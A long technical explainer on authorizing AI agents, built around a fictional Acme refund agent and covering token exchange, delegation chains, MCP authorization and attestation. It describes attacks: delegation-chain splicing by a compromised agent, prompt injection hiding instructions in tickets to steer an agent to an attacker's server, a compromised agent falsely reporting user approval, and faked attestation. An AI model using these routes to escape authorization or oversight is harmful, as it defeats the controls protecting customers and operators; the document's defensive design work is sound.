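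Kasselman and colleagues forbid an agent from treating a user's click on a button in its own chat window as sufficient authorization. They require a grant from the authorization server, because a compromised agent could falsely report that the user had clicked.

The notification can include a short message about the request, which South expects will help users make informed decisions. But if the model writes that message, Alice could read "refund for a damaged lamp" without seeing that she is approving a 400-euro refund. The authorization server should show her the order and amount from the structured details, so she sees exactly what the token will permit.

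South presents CIBA as a solution for agents that work while the user is away. But Kasselman and colleagues note that only the client can start a CIBA request, which fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through a task. They think further specification work may be necessary. For instance, the payment program might flag a refund as suspicious after the agent has submitted it. The program can't start the approval through the agent's CIBA session, so it has to refuse the refund and rely on the agent to ask Alice.

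### Approval fatigue

Frequent approval prompts can train people to approve actions without reading the details. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the proposed actions are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

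Hyrax reports a more informative test by Anthropic, in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline during the session.

Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product, which now lets the classifier make many of these decisions by default. Shell commands are also harder to judge than a refund with a clear amount and order number, so support staff might do better than the people in the test. Even so, a catch rate of 17% early in a session, when people had seen few prompts, suggests that fatigue was only part of the problem.

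At Acme, prompting for every refund would quickly produce this kind of repetition. If 20 employees shared 2,000 tickets a day, each would get 100 prompts a day. If the agent could pay refunds of up to 50 euros without asking, and only 2% were larger, each would get about two. South recommends a similar approach, permitting routine actions automatically and using CIBA for unusual ones.

When nobody reviews a refund, Acme has to rely on the payment program to check the amount against the purchase price. This check catches a request for 49 euros on a 40-euro order, no matter how many tickets came before it.

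Asking about a whole plan may also work better than asking about each step. Hyrax reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Another explanation is that plans more often contain something to disagree with. For a ticket that needs several actions, Acme could show Alice one page listing the refund, the new address and the replacement item, and limit the agent's tokens to what she approves there.

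## Passing authority from one agent to another

The refund agent gets Acme's order records through the order-lookup agent, which queries a database. The database therefore receives a request from a program Alice has never dealt with, and has to check whether that program may read an order on her authority.

### Alice's authority at each hop

Both agents use token exchange. The refund agent exchanges Alice's token from the support application for this one, which it sends to the order-lookup agent:

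```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "aud": "spiffe://acme.example/support/order-lookup",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent"
  },
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796470500
}
```

To call the database, the order-lookup agent makes a second exchange, with the token above as the subject token and its own JWT-SVID as the actor token. It receives:

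```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "aud": "orders-db",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/support/order-lookup",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent"
    }
  },
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796470500
}
```

Alice remains in `sub` throughout. The outermost `act` identifies the agent now using the token, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous agent. If a third agent were added, its `act` would become the outermost, and the other two would each move one level deeper.

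These entries only identify agents. Jones and colleagues exclude expiry times and audiences from `act`, and the authorization server signs the token as a whole. The nested entry is therefore the server's record of the refund agent's part, and the refund agent does not sign it.

### Which actors count in an access decision

Section 4.1 of the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, allows the database to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Here, those are Alice, the scope, the audience, the expiry time and the order-lookup agent. Earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions."

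Other documents sometimes misstate this rule. For example, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says that nesting lets services "trace the actor lineage for authorization decisions". The standard allows services to trace the earlier actors, but not to base authorization decisions on them.

This matters if Acme wants to treat some lookups more strictly than others. The refund agent's model reads text from customers, so it is more exposed to prompt injection than, say, a warehouse program that uses the same order-lookup agent. The database can't base a stricter rule on the nested `refund-agent` entry, so Acme has to put the limit in the top-level claims. Its authorization server could issue the refund agent a token for order 58213 only, and refuse to widen it in later exchanges. The database would then enforce the limit whichever agent was calling.

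### A chain that never happened

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya reported a weakness called delegation chain splicing to the IETF's OAuth working group. During a token exchange, the authorization server checks that the subject token and the actor token are each valid, but the standard, RFC 8693, doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. According to the write-up, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, an attacker who controls one agent can combine tokens from two tasks into a delegation that never took place.

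Suppose Bob in Acme's accounts department asks an export agent to send a year of orders to the auditors. The database lets the export agent download every order that its user may see, whereas the order-lookup agent can read only one at a time. An attacker has taken over the refund agent and finds the export agent's JWT-SVID in a shared log:

```
{
  "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/accounts/export-agent",
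  "aud": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "exp": 1796470440
}
```

The attacker requests an exchange with this as the actor token. The subject token is the one that the refund agent obtained for its call to the order-lookup agent. Both tokens have valid signatures and neither has expired, so the server issues a new one:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
  "aud": "orders-db",
  "sub": "alice",
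  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/accounts/export-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent"
    }
  },
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1796470500
}
```

The export agent was working for Bob and had nothing to do with Alice's ticket. But if the token is a bearer token, the attacker can use it to download every order Alice can see.

Splicing endangers even services that don't rely on the history in a token. In this example, the database follows section 4.1 exactly and still misidentifies the current actor, because the false entry is the one that names the current actor. The write-up presents splicing mainly as a danger to services that do use the history, for instance to count hops or to reconstruct who authorized an action.

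The evidence that this is a practical problem is limited. The write-up derives the attack from the text of the standard, with help from AI tools, and reports no test against a real authorization server. Chhaya at first cited a critical 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft Entra ID as a precedent. Lombardo replied that the vulnerability came from an unsigned token and a missing check on which customer's data the token was for, and Chhaya accepted the correction.

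### Checks on the actor and the audience

Acme's authorization server could prevent this splice in two ways. One is to enforce the `may_act` claim. If that claim in the refund agent's token listed only the order-lookup agent, the server would reject the export agent's SVID. However, the claim is optional. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on an OAuth draft for agents, also pointed out on the mailing list that an agent may not know which other agents it needs until it is working on the task. Listing every possible agent in advance would make tokens very large and require someone to predict the whole chain.

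The other is to require the subject token's audience to match the actor token's subject. The refund agent's token is addressed to the order-lookup agent, so only the order-lookup agent could act with it. This needs no list of future agents. Chhaya thought it was the right basis for a repair but described several ways it could fail:

- A token with no audience can't be checked, and one with several audiences lets several agents pass.
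- If each replica of an agent has its own name, an exact comparison with the service's name fails. Acme avoids this because its replicas share a name.
- A compromised refund agent could first ask the server for a new token addressed to the export agent. If the server agreed, the names would match and the splice would succeed.

The last problem is the most serious. To prevent it, the server has to check, before issuing the new token, whether the refund agent may pass Alice's authority to the export agent at all. Chhaya therefore recommended checking the audience and `may_act`, or an equivalent policy, at every exchange. This requires a request to the authorization server at each hop, so an outage there would stop agents from delegating anything.

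Lombardo opposed making such checks mandatory. He argued that an agent chooses its path as it goes, so the server can't know every later recipient when it issues a token, and that even a matching audience may not be enough to justify approving an exchange. He wanted each server to judge the risk itself, using details the agent supplies about what it intends to do. Chhaya answered that implementers can't judge a risk they have never heard of, and now asked only that a specification name the attacks and recommend a few defaults. They agreed that this belongs in a separate draft, not in RFC 8693.

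Even with both checks, the attack can work if the attacker controls the intended next agent. A compromised order-lookup agent, for example, is the correct audience and a permitted actor for every token the refund agent sends it, so it could use the token from Alice's ticket while working on a colleague's ticket. Both checks would pass because the names they compare are the same for both tickets.

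The database can also confirm that its caller is the latest agent in the chain, as Liu and colleagues require of services. With mutual TLS, the compromised refund agent would have to present the export agent's certificate and prove that it holds the matching private key, which it couldn't do with only a copied JWT-SVID. The check wouldn't help if the attacker controlled both agents.

Acme's most useful protection is the narrow permission. If the refund agent's token covers only order 58213 and the server rejects requests to widen it, the spliced token also covers only that order, so the attacker gains nothing by adding a more powerful agent's name.

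### Signed records of each hop

Several proposals add evidence about each hop to the token. Liu and colleagues propose a `delegation_chain` claim, which is a list of records with the most recent first. Acme's would have one record:

```
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "delegator_id": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent",
    "delegatee_id": "spiffe://acme.example/support/order-lookup",
    "delegation_timestamp": 1796470200,
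    "scope": "orders:read",
    "delegator_signature": "<refund agent's signature>",
    "as_signature": "<authorization server's signature>"
  }
]
```

The authorization server must sign each record, and the draft recommends that the delegating agent sign it too. With both signatures, a compromised server can't forge a delegation on its own, and the refund agent can't later deny having made one. A compromised refund agent could still sign a record that passes Alice's authority to the export agent, but investigators could use the signature to trace the record to the refund agent. The draft also recommends asking the user before an agent delegates to a new agent for the first time. Alice could then refuse, unless she had stopped reading such prompts.

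The June 2026 version has some practical problems. A service must check that the chain is continuous by comparing the delegator in each older record with the recipient in the next newer one. These fields are the wrong way round, so the draft's own two-hop example would fail the check. Services are also supposed to get an agent's public key from SPIFFE's bundle endpoint, but a SPIFFE bundle contains the signing authority's keys, not those of individual agents. Since SPIRE replaces agents' keys frequently, Acme would have to store old certificates to verify agents' signatures in a later investigation.

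Each record adds about 500 to 1,000 bytes. Five hops, the recommended maximum, could add as much as 5 KB, and many proxies limit request headers to 8 KB. The token can instead contain a link to the full chain, but the service then has to make another request to read it.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same through every exchange. It keeps the nested `act` claim and offers two levels of evidence. In the "declared" profiles, services rely on the authorization server's statement that the chain is continuous. In the "verified" profiles, each agent signs a proof of its own step, and the token contains a value computed from the steps so far.

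The verified profiles are better suited to preventing the splice with a stolen SVID because the export agent would have to sign a step in Alice's workflow. The attacker would therefore need the agent's private key or its cooperation. An auditor can check the steps later only if somebody has kept the proofs.

Prasad and colleagues also let a company choose how much of the chain each service sees: all of it, a selected part or only the current actor. This addresses another of Lombardo's concerns, that a full chain discloses past interactions. But a service can't apply a rule about earlier agents if the token hides them.

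McGuinness's *OAuth Actor Receipts* proposes independently signed evidence of earlier hops, so a service needn't rely on the latest issuer to have copied the chain accurately. This matters more when several companies issue tokens than inside Acme, where one server issues them all.

### Transaction tokens

A transaction token is a short-lived signed token that accompanies a request through the services of one trust domain. A central transaction token service issues it, and can replace it with a narrower one along the way. Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, adds information about the agents involved. By the time the order-lookup agent calls the database, the token would include:

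```
"sub": "alice",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent"
},
"scope": "orders:read",
"agentic_ctx": {
  "originator": {
    "id": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent"
  },
  "proximate_agent": {
    "id": "spiffe://acme.example/support/order-lookup"
  },
  "chain_metadata": { "hop_count": 2 }
}
```

Each time authority passes to a new agent, the service updates `proximate_agent` and adds one to the hop count. It may reduce the scope but never extend it. Agents do not sign anything. In a chain of three or more agents, those between the first and last appear only in the service's log.

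Unlike RFC 8693, Raut's draft encourages rules based on the first agent in the chain. Acme could therefore limit lookups to a single order when the refund agent starts the chain, and allow more when the warehouse program does. But the draft also changes the meaning of `act`, which always identifies the agent that obtained the original access token. A database that applied section 4.1 of RFC 8693 to this token would mistake the refund agent for the current actor.

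The token's audience is the whole trust domain, so a thief could try it at any Acme service. An agent can also forward the token it received without requesting a replacement, in which case the record omits that agent's name and hop. Raut requires companies that enforce rules on hop counts to treat such tokens as non-compliant. The database could detect a forwarded token by comparing the caller's certificate with `proximate_agent`.

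### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In all these designs, a central server has to issue each narrower token. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which an agent can narrow its own token without contacting the issuer. For chains of agents it uses Biscuit, an existing token format made of signed blocks. Each holder can add a block but can't remove or change the earlier ones. For Alice's ticket, the blocks might be:

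1. Acme's support application signs a block that allows reading order 58213 and refunding up to 40 euros, with at most two further delegations.
2. The refund agent adds a block for the order-lookup agent that allows only reading the order, and signs it.
3. The database verifies the signatures and checks the request against both blocks.

If the refund agent wrote "read all orders" in its block, the database would still reject a request for any other order because of the first block. The agent must also give a reason for the delegation, but the protocol requires only that the text not be empty.

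Prakash built the protocol in Python and Rust and measured its overhead on a laptop. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. Verifying a token with five delegations took 0.45 milliseconds in Python and 0.75 in Rust. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol took 2.35 milliseconds out of an average total of 2,749, or 0.086%. Waiting for the model took almost all of the rest, so speed is not a reason to avoid signed delegation.

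The security test is less informative. Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each, and AIP blocked all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed JWTs blocked four of the six attacks. They missed excessive delegation and an empty reason, but both break rules that AIP defines and ordinary JWTs don't contain. Repeating an attack on software that applies fixed rules reveals little after the first attempt. None of the six attacks was a splice, and none involved an agent misusing permissions it properly had.

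Working without a central server has drawbacks when money is involved. A spending limit in an AIP token sets a ceiling for that token but doesn't keep a running total. If the refund agent gave two other agents 40 euros each, both tokens would be valid, and the payments service would have to detect that the refund had already gone through. Prakash also relies mainly on tokens expiring within an hour rather than on a system for cancelling them, so a thief can reuse a captured token until it expires.

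### How the proposals compare

| Approach | Who signs at each hop | Who can narrow permissions | What the database must fetch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested `act` | Authorization server | Authorization server | The server's public key | Published standard |
| `delegation_chain` | Authorization server, and preferably the delegating agent | Authorization server, at the agent's request | The server's key, and agents' keys to check their signatures | Individual draft, June 2026 |
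| Verifiable actor chains | Authorization server, and the acting agent in verified profiles | Authorization server | The server's key, and stored proofs for an audit | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Transaction tokens with agent extension | Transaction token service | Transaction token service | The service's key, and optional details about agents | Base adopted by the OAuth working group; extension an individual draft, October 2026 |
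| Agent Identity Protocol | Delegating agent | Any holder | The first signer's public key | Research paper with open-source code, March 2026 |

An individual draft represents only its authors' views, and anyone can post one. McGuinness's two April 2026 drafts on actors are also individual. Prasad and colleagues addressed an earlier version of their draft to the IETF's SPICE working group before moving it to OAuth. Raut's extension was still an individual draft in early December.

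Acme can manage with nested `act` claims for now, because one authorization server issues all its tokens and keeps a log of every exchange. Acme should add the audience and `may_act` checks and make each permission as narrow as the task allows. Transaction tokens are worth considering if requests start to pass through many internal services.

### Permissions with different names

A narrower permission is easy to recognise when both services use the same names. `orders:read` is clearly part of `orders:read refunds:create`. But Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each scope to the service that uses it. Acme's database, for example, might use the scope `db:select:orders`. If that scope lets a program read the whole table, it is wider than the order-lookup agent's `orders:read`, which covers one order at a time. Software that compares only the text of the two scopes can't detect that one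 is wider.

Two examples in the draft by Liu and colleagues show how easily the comparison goes wrong. In one, an agent with `cart:read inventory:read` delegates `inventory:read:item:123`, which is meant to be narrower, but a literal comparison would reject it because it isn't in the original list. In the other, the first agent delegates a policy that allows only the action `cart_op`, and the second delegates one that allows `inventory_check` for a single item. Taken literally, the second policy permits something the first forbids, even though the draft prohibits any expansion.

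The draft makes the scope in each record optional, so the database may not have both permissions to compare. Liu and colleagues accept that, for complex policies, proving that one is narrower than another may be computationally intractable. They therefore let a service rely on the authorization server's signature as evidence that the server has already checked.

AIP tests each request against every block, so it doesn't have to compare policies to find which is narrower. If one block allows only order 58213 and another allows only orders below 100 euros, the database checks that the request satisfies both. The blocks still have to use terms the database can interpret, so somebody has to specify which table row an "order" in the refund agent's block refers to.

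Acme can keep these translations in its authorization server. When the order-lookup agent exchanges a token to look up order 58213, the server would issue permission to read only that row. Someone has to review the translation whenever either service changes its permissions. Acme can arrange this for its own agents and database, but for the payments service it has to agree with the other company on what each permission means.

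## Connecting to services run by other organisations

Acme's own programs all trust the same SPIRE server and authorization server. The payments service belongs to another company and trusts neither, so it cannot check an SVID or token from Acme. The solution depends on the existing relationship between the two companies. Their engineers may be able to exchange keys, or the payments company may already let Acme's staff log in through Acme's identity provider, the service where they sign in to their work applications. The two companies may also have had no contact at all.

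### Exchanging keys with SPIFFE federation

In SPIFFE federation, one trust domain obtains the public keys it needs to check another's SVIDs. A file called a trust bundle contains those keys. Acme publishes its bundle at a web address, and the payments company downloads it regularly. SPIFFE's federation specification requires the payments company to configure three values first:

```
Bundle endpoint URL:      https://acme.example/spiffe/bundle.json
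Bundle endpoint profile:  https_web
Trust domain:             acme.example
```

The profile determines whether the payments company authenticates the server at that address using an ordinary website certificate (`https_web`) or an SVID (`https_spiffe`).

The payments company has to enter the trust domain's name because the bundle doesn't contain it. Guessing the name from the web address is dangerous. In SPIFFE's example, a web-hosting company lets customers publish files under its domain. A customer could publish a bundle there, and a partner that guessed the trust domain from the address would accept the customer's keys as the hosting company's. The specification also warns against sending these values by ordinary email, which an attacker can forge or alter.

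Federation works in one direction. Acme's bundle lets the payments service identify the refund agent, but the agent needs the payments company's bundle to check that company's SVIDs. The payments company doesn't have to run SPIFFE to accept Acme's SVIDs, because its payments service can download Acme's bundle and check them directly.

Acme should publish a new signing key well before using it, so partners have time to download it. SPIFFE recommends waiting three to five times the refresh interval, which is 15 to 25 minutes if partners check every five minutes. To end the relationship, the payments company deletes Acme's bundle everywhere and stops downloading new ones.

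Once the payments service has the bundle, it can verify every name in `acme.example`, so it needs its own rule that only `refund-agent` may request refunds. It also has to trust Acme to issue SVIDs carefully.

Federation also doesn't give the payments service any information about Alice. Federation is enough for the nightly retries, which the agent makes on Acme's behalf, but for Alice's refund the agent also needs a way to pass her authority to the service.

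### Using Acme's logins for API access

Alice may already have an account at the payments company, where she checks on refunds in a web dashboard. If she signs in through Acme's identity provider, the payments company already accepts Acme's word for who she is. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, also known as Cross-App Access, extends that trust from logins to requests by programs. Suppose `auth.acme.example` is Acme's identity provider as well as its authorization server. Under the IETF draft, the refund would go like this:

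1. Alice signs in to the refund agent through Acme's identity provider. The agent receives an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. The agent sends the ID token back to the identity provider in a token exchange. It asks for a grant addressed to the payments company's authorization server.
3. The identity provider confirms that it issued the ID token to this agent. It then checks an administrator's policy on what the agent may do for Alice at the payments company, and can narrow or refuse the request.
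4. The identity provider signs the grant, and the agent presents it to the payments company's authorization server. The agent also authenticates itself there.
5. That server checks the grant, finds Alice's account, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
6. The agent uses the access token to request the refund.

The grant could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.acme.example",
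  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "https://auth.payments.example",
  "client_id": "spiffe://acme.example/support/refund-agent",
  "jti": "7c1e94d0b2",
  "iat": 1796470200,
  "exp": 1796470500,
  "resource": "https://api.payments.example",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "refund",
      "order": "58213",
      "amount": "40.00",
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  ]
}
```

The payments company's server must reject a grant with any other audience, or one whose `client_id` doesn't match the program that authenticated in step 4. A thief who copied the grant would therefore also need the agent's credentials to use it. The payments company still issues its own access tokens, so it can refuse a refund that Acme's identity provider approved. It doesn't ask Alice for consent, because Acme's administrator has already decided what the agent may do for her.

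The check in step 3 prevents the agent from using the ID token that Alice's support application received, so Acme must register the agent as an application that staff sign in to. Alice may not notice the extra login if she already has a session with the identity provider.

The draft has other limits:

- It works only for users, so it can't cover the nightly retries.
- It doesn't define how to process an actor token. If the refund agent delegated the payment to another agent, the payments company would have no standard record of the refund agent's part. The draft warns that a client could combine a valid user token with an unrelated actor token, much as in the splicing attack that Chhaya described.
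- Its sample access token lasts 24 hours, so the agent could keep using one for up to a day after Acme suspended Alice's account.

### The general method behind the grant

The Identity Assertion grant is a specialised form of identity chaining, which *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) defines more loosely. The agent first finds the payments company's authorization server, either from a fixed setting or from information that the payments service publishes. It then exchanges a token at Acme for a signed grant, exchanges the grant at the payments company for an access token, and uses the access token to call the payments service.

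In the general method, the agent can start with any token that Acme's authorization server accepts, including the one from Alice's support application. The payments company only has to trust the keys Acme uses to sign grants and be able to identify the user in each grant. It doesn't need to use Acme for logins.

Either server can change the claims, which the draft calls claims transcription. In one of its examples, a bank sends a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit but leaves out the type of account, which the gateway doesn't need. Acme could similarly replace `alice` with her account name at the payments company, remove her department and pass on her 100-euro limit. The draft doesn't specify the format of these claims, so the two companies would have to agree whether the 100-euro limit applies to each refund or to the day's total.

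This flexibility leaves the companies with more to get right. The grant is a bearer token, and the general method only suggests protections such as a short lifetime, single use and client authentication. If both companies already use the same identity provider, the stricter Identity Assertion grant is the better choice. Schwenkschuster and colleagues also advise the payments company not to issue refresh tokens, because the agent could use one to keep getting new access tokens after Alice had logged out at Acme.

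The general method is also closer to becoming a standard than the Identity Assertion grant. According to Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026), the IETF's steering group approved it over the summer, and it has since been waiting for final editing. The IETF's approval notice lists implementations, including version 26.5 of Keycloak, an open-source identity server. The Identity Assertion grant is still a working-group draft, and its May 2026 version expired on 22 November.

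### Registering with an unfamiliar service

Both methods require people at the two companies to set something up in advance. An agent that chooses tools during a task may need a service that nobody at Acme has dealt with. OAuth servers normally issue tokens only to registered clients, and a developer usually registers the client by hand on the other company's website and receives a client ID.

Dynamic client registration automates this step. The program sends its name and its redirect addresses, where a user's browser may return after login, and the server replies with a client ID. If anyone can register, an attacker's program could register as "Acme refund agent", and Alice would see that name on the consent page. The server also accumulates a record for every registration and may not be able to tell which records belong to the same agent.

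With a Client ID Metadata Document, the client ID is a web address, and the authorization server downloads the client's details from it. Acme could publish this document:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://acme.example/agents/refund-agent.json",
  "client_name": "Acme refund agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://support.acme.example/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "private_key_jwt",
  "jwks_uri": "https://acme.example/agents/keys.json"
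}
```

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires the server to check that the `client_id` in the document exactly matches the address the document came from. The server must also check that the redirect address in a login request is listed in the document. An impostor could send Acme's address as its own client ID, but the login code would go to `support.acme.example`, which the impostor doesn't control.

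The document therefore shows that whoever controls `acme.example` vouches for these details. It doesn't identify the company legally responsible for the agent or show that the agent is safe. Someone could buy `acme-refunds.example` and publish an equally valid document there, so the consent page should show the domain as well as the name. If Acme let its domain lapse, the next owner would also control the agent's identity.

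Redirect addresses give much weaker protection on a laptop. The address is usually on the laptop itself, so a malicious program there can use the same client ID and receive the login code. For an agent on Acme's servers, the last two lines of the document add a better check. They require a signature from the agent and give the location of the public keys the payments company needs to check it.

Downloading from an address that a stranger supplied is also risky. An attacker could supply an address inside the payments company's network, so the server should refuse private addresses.

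The proposal that added these documents to Model Context Protocol lets a protected server accept only trusted domains or specific clients. A payments company should accept only the domains of customers with a contract. The companies would then still need some prior contact, but an administrator would only have to add `acme.example` to a list.

### How MCP's authorization rules changed

Suppose the payments company offers refunds through an MCP server. The refund agent can find out how to connect without any instructions from a developer:

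1. It calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a metadata file.
2. The metadata file identifies the authorization server.
3. The agent downloads that server's own metadata, which lists its addresses and the methods it supports.
4. The agent sends its client ID, Alice signs in and approves, and the agent receives a token for this MCP server.

MCP reached this arrangement over several revisions:

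| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | Introduced OAuth, with the MCP server typically acting as its own authorization server. Recommended dynamic registration. |
| 18 June 2025 | Separated the MCP server from the authorization server. Required tokens to specify the MCP server they are for. |
| 25 November 2025 | Recommended metadata documents and made dynamic registration optional. |
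| 28 July 2026 | Deprecated dynamic registration. Added checks on which authorization server sent a response and which one issued a client's credentials. |

*The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* points out that restricted tokens have been mandatory since mid-2025, although some accounts treat them as new in the latest revision.

The July 2026 revision also addresses mix-up attacks, which can occur when an agent uses several authorization servers. Suppose the refund agent also connects to a parcel-tracking service whose authorization server is malicious. That server redirects Alice's browser to the payments company's login page, and Alice approves. The agent still treats the login as the tracking service's, so it sends the payments company's login code to the malicious server. If the response carrying the code identifies its issuer, the agent can detect that the code came from a different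 server and stop.

Model Context Protocol's official changelog, *Key Changes*, requires clients to check the issuer if the response contains one, but only recommends that authorization servers include it. This is weaker than the Agentic AI Foundation's description, which calls the check mandatory. If the payments company's server leaves the issuer out, the agent has nothing to compare. The changelog does prohibit clients from using credentials from one authorization server with another.

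Dynamic registration is deprecated, but it should remain until at least late July 2027 for servers that don't support metadata documents, because MCP now keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months. Surveys of deployed MCP servers have also found many that don't meet the published rules.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six refinements to authorization in the July revision. Tabata stresses that none is a new concept, as each applies long-standing OAuth practice to agents. Under one of them, an agent that needs another permission during a task should request its earlier permissions again along with the new one. This prevents it from losing access halfway, but its token can become more powerful as the task goes on, which is a drawback for agents that handle untrusted text.

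These rules don't determine which services the agent should use. If a hidden sentence in a ticket directs the model to an MCP server at `payments-acme.example`, the connection steps work there too. The attacker couldn't use the resulting token at the real payments service, but the agent might still send the attacker's server the customer's details. Acme should have the program connect only to servers on a list that the model can't change.

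### Replacing 6,000 consent screens

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* explains that in a standard MCP deployment, each user separately authorizes a client to use each server. If 500 Acme employees used one AI application with 12 services, they would have to complete 6,000 consent screens between them. A second AI application would add another 6,000.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an MCP extension that uses the Identity Assertion grant to remove these 6,000 screens. An administrator approves each of the 12 services once, and employees get access according to their groups and roles in the identity provider. They still have to sign in to the AI application.

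*Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed the extension on 4 June 2025. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), published on MCP's official blog on 18 June 2026, announced that the extension was stable and listed Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters.

The reduction in screens depends on how many services support the extension. The Model Context Protocol's interest group for the extension notes that it is useful only if the identity provider, the AI application and the service's authorization server all work together. If only five of Acme's 12 services supported it, employees would still face 7 × 500 = 3,500 screens. Support is uneven even among the companies that have built it. Atlassian, for example, described its version as a private beta.

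Central control also makes it simpler to remove access. According to the extension's Model Context Protocol page, administrators don't have to revoke access separately for each client and server. But this mainly stops new tokens from being issued, and existing tokens may work until they expire.

A service should also check who signed the assertion it receives. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth* explains that Claude can present an assertion from the customer's identity provider or one that Claude issues itself. With the second kind, the service relies on Anthropic to identify the employee. The payments company should accept only assertions signed by Acme's identity provider if it wants that provider to approve each connection.

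Acme loses little protection by removing the consent screens. Employees use them to connect a service, usually with broad permissions, rather than to approve a particular refund. Acme can still require Alice to approve a large refund on her phone.

### Agents on consumer websites

Acme faces the opposite problem when its customers use their own agents. A customer might give a personal AI assistant the password to their Acme account and ask it to return a lamp. The assistant opens Acme's website in a browser, logs in and files the ticket. Acme has no contract with the assistant's developer and no shared identity provider, and the login looks like the customer's own.

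NIST considers consumer services harder than workplace ones because the company has little or no control over the agent's identity. It warns that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, would let the assistant identify its operator. The operator publishes public keys at a web address, and the assistant signs its requests with HTTP Message Signatures, which WIMSE also uses. Acme downloads the keys and checks that the request came from that operator's software. Acme could then slow down a misbehaving agent without affecting human visitors.

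The signature identifies the operator but not the customer. If a million people use the same assistant, their requests may all carry signatures from the same key. Signing is voluntary, so Acme can recognise agents that sign, but it can't assume that an unsigned visitor is human.

NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of looking at ways to give agents authenticators tied to a user's identity. With such an authenticator, Acme could verify which customer the assistant was acting for without the customer handing over a password. Acme would still need to decide what the assistant may do in the account. The two approaches could work together, with one identifying the operator and the other the customer.

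Critics of signed-agent schemes worry that websites will start to block every agent they don't recognise. A large AI company could easily get onto the approved lists, but a volunteer who writes a tool for blind shoppers might not. Companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites and already accepts these signatures, would have the most power to exclude agents.

Anyone with a web address can publish a key for Web Bot Auth, which doesn't require a central register. However, the lists that websites and their suppliers build on top of it could exclude new developers. This is a serious risk, because a new developer's key would be valid but have no reputation, and a cautious website might treat requests signed with it as if they were unsigned.

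Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, and they want organisations to admit only registered agents.

Their argument is much stronger for an agent that moves money than for one that reads a web page. Acme could let any visitor, signed or not, read its returns policy, and let a customer's assistant file a return once the customer has approved it. If the assistant asks to send the refund to a different bank account, Acme should require the customer to confirm the new account personally. That protects the customer even if the assistant is registered, because a registered agent can still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

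## Proving which model and configuration is running

SPIRE can keep renewing the refund agent's SVID after the agent's prompt, tools or model has changed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid SVID while running a compromised model.

Remote attestation can provide evidence about these parts. One computer reports what software it is running, and another checks the report before trusting it.

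### From evidence to a result

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the IETF's standard vocabulary for this. If Acme wanted to issue SVIDs only to refund agents with an approved configuration, the process could go like this:

1. Acme records the hashes of the approved configuration. These are the reference values.
2. Acme's credential issuer sends the agent's machine a new nonce, so that the machine can't reuse an old report.
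3. A protected part of the machine hashes the software that is running, then signs the hashes and the nonce. The signed report is the evidence, and the machine is the attester.
4. A verifier checks the signature. It relies on an endorsement, a statement from the hardware's manufacturer that the signing key belongs to a genuine device.
5. The verifier compares the hashes with the reference values and produces an attestation result.
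6. The issuer is the relying party here. It reads the result and decides whether to issue the SVID.

The verifier and the issuer apply separate rules. The verifier might report that the configuration is correct but the machine's firmware is old. The issuer could accept the old firmware for a newsletter program but refuse it for an agent that makes payments.

The evidence is only as trustworthy as the software that collects it. Typically the firmware measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the agent. An attacker who controls the operating system can make it report the approved prompt's hash whatever prompt the agent is using.

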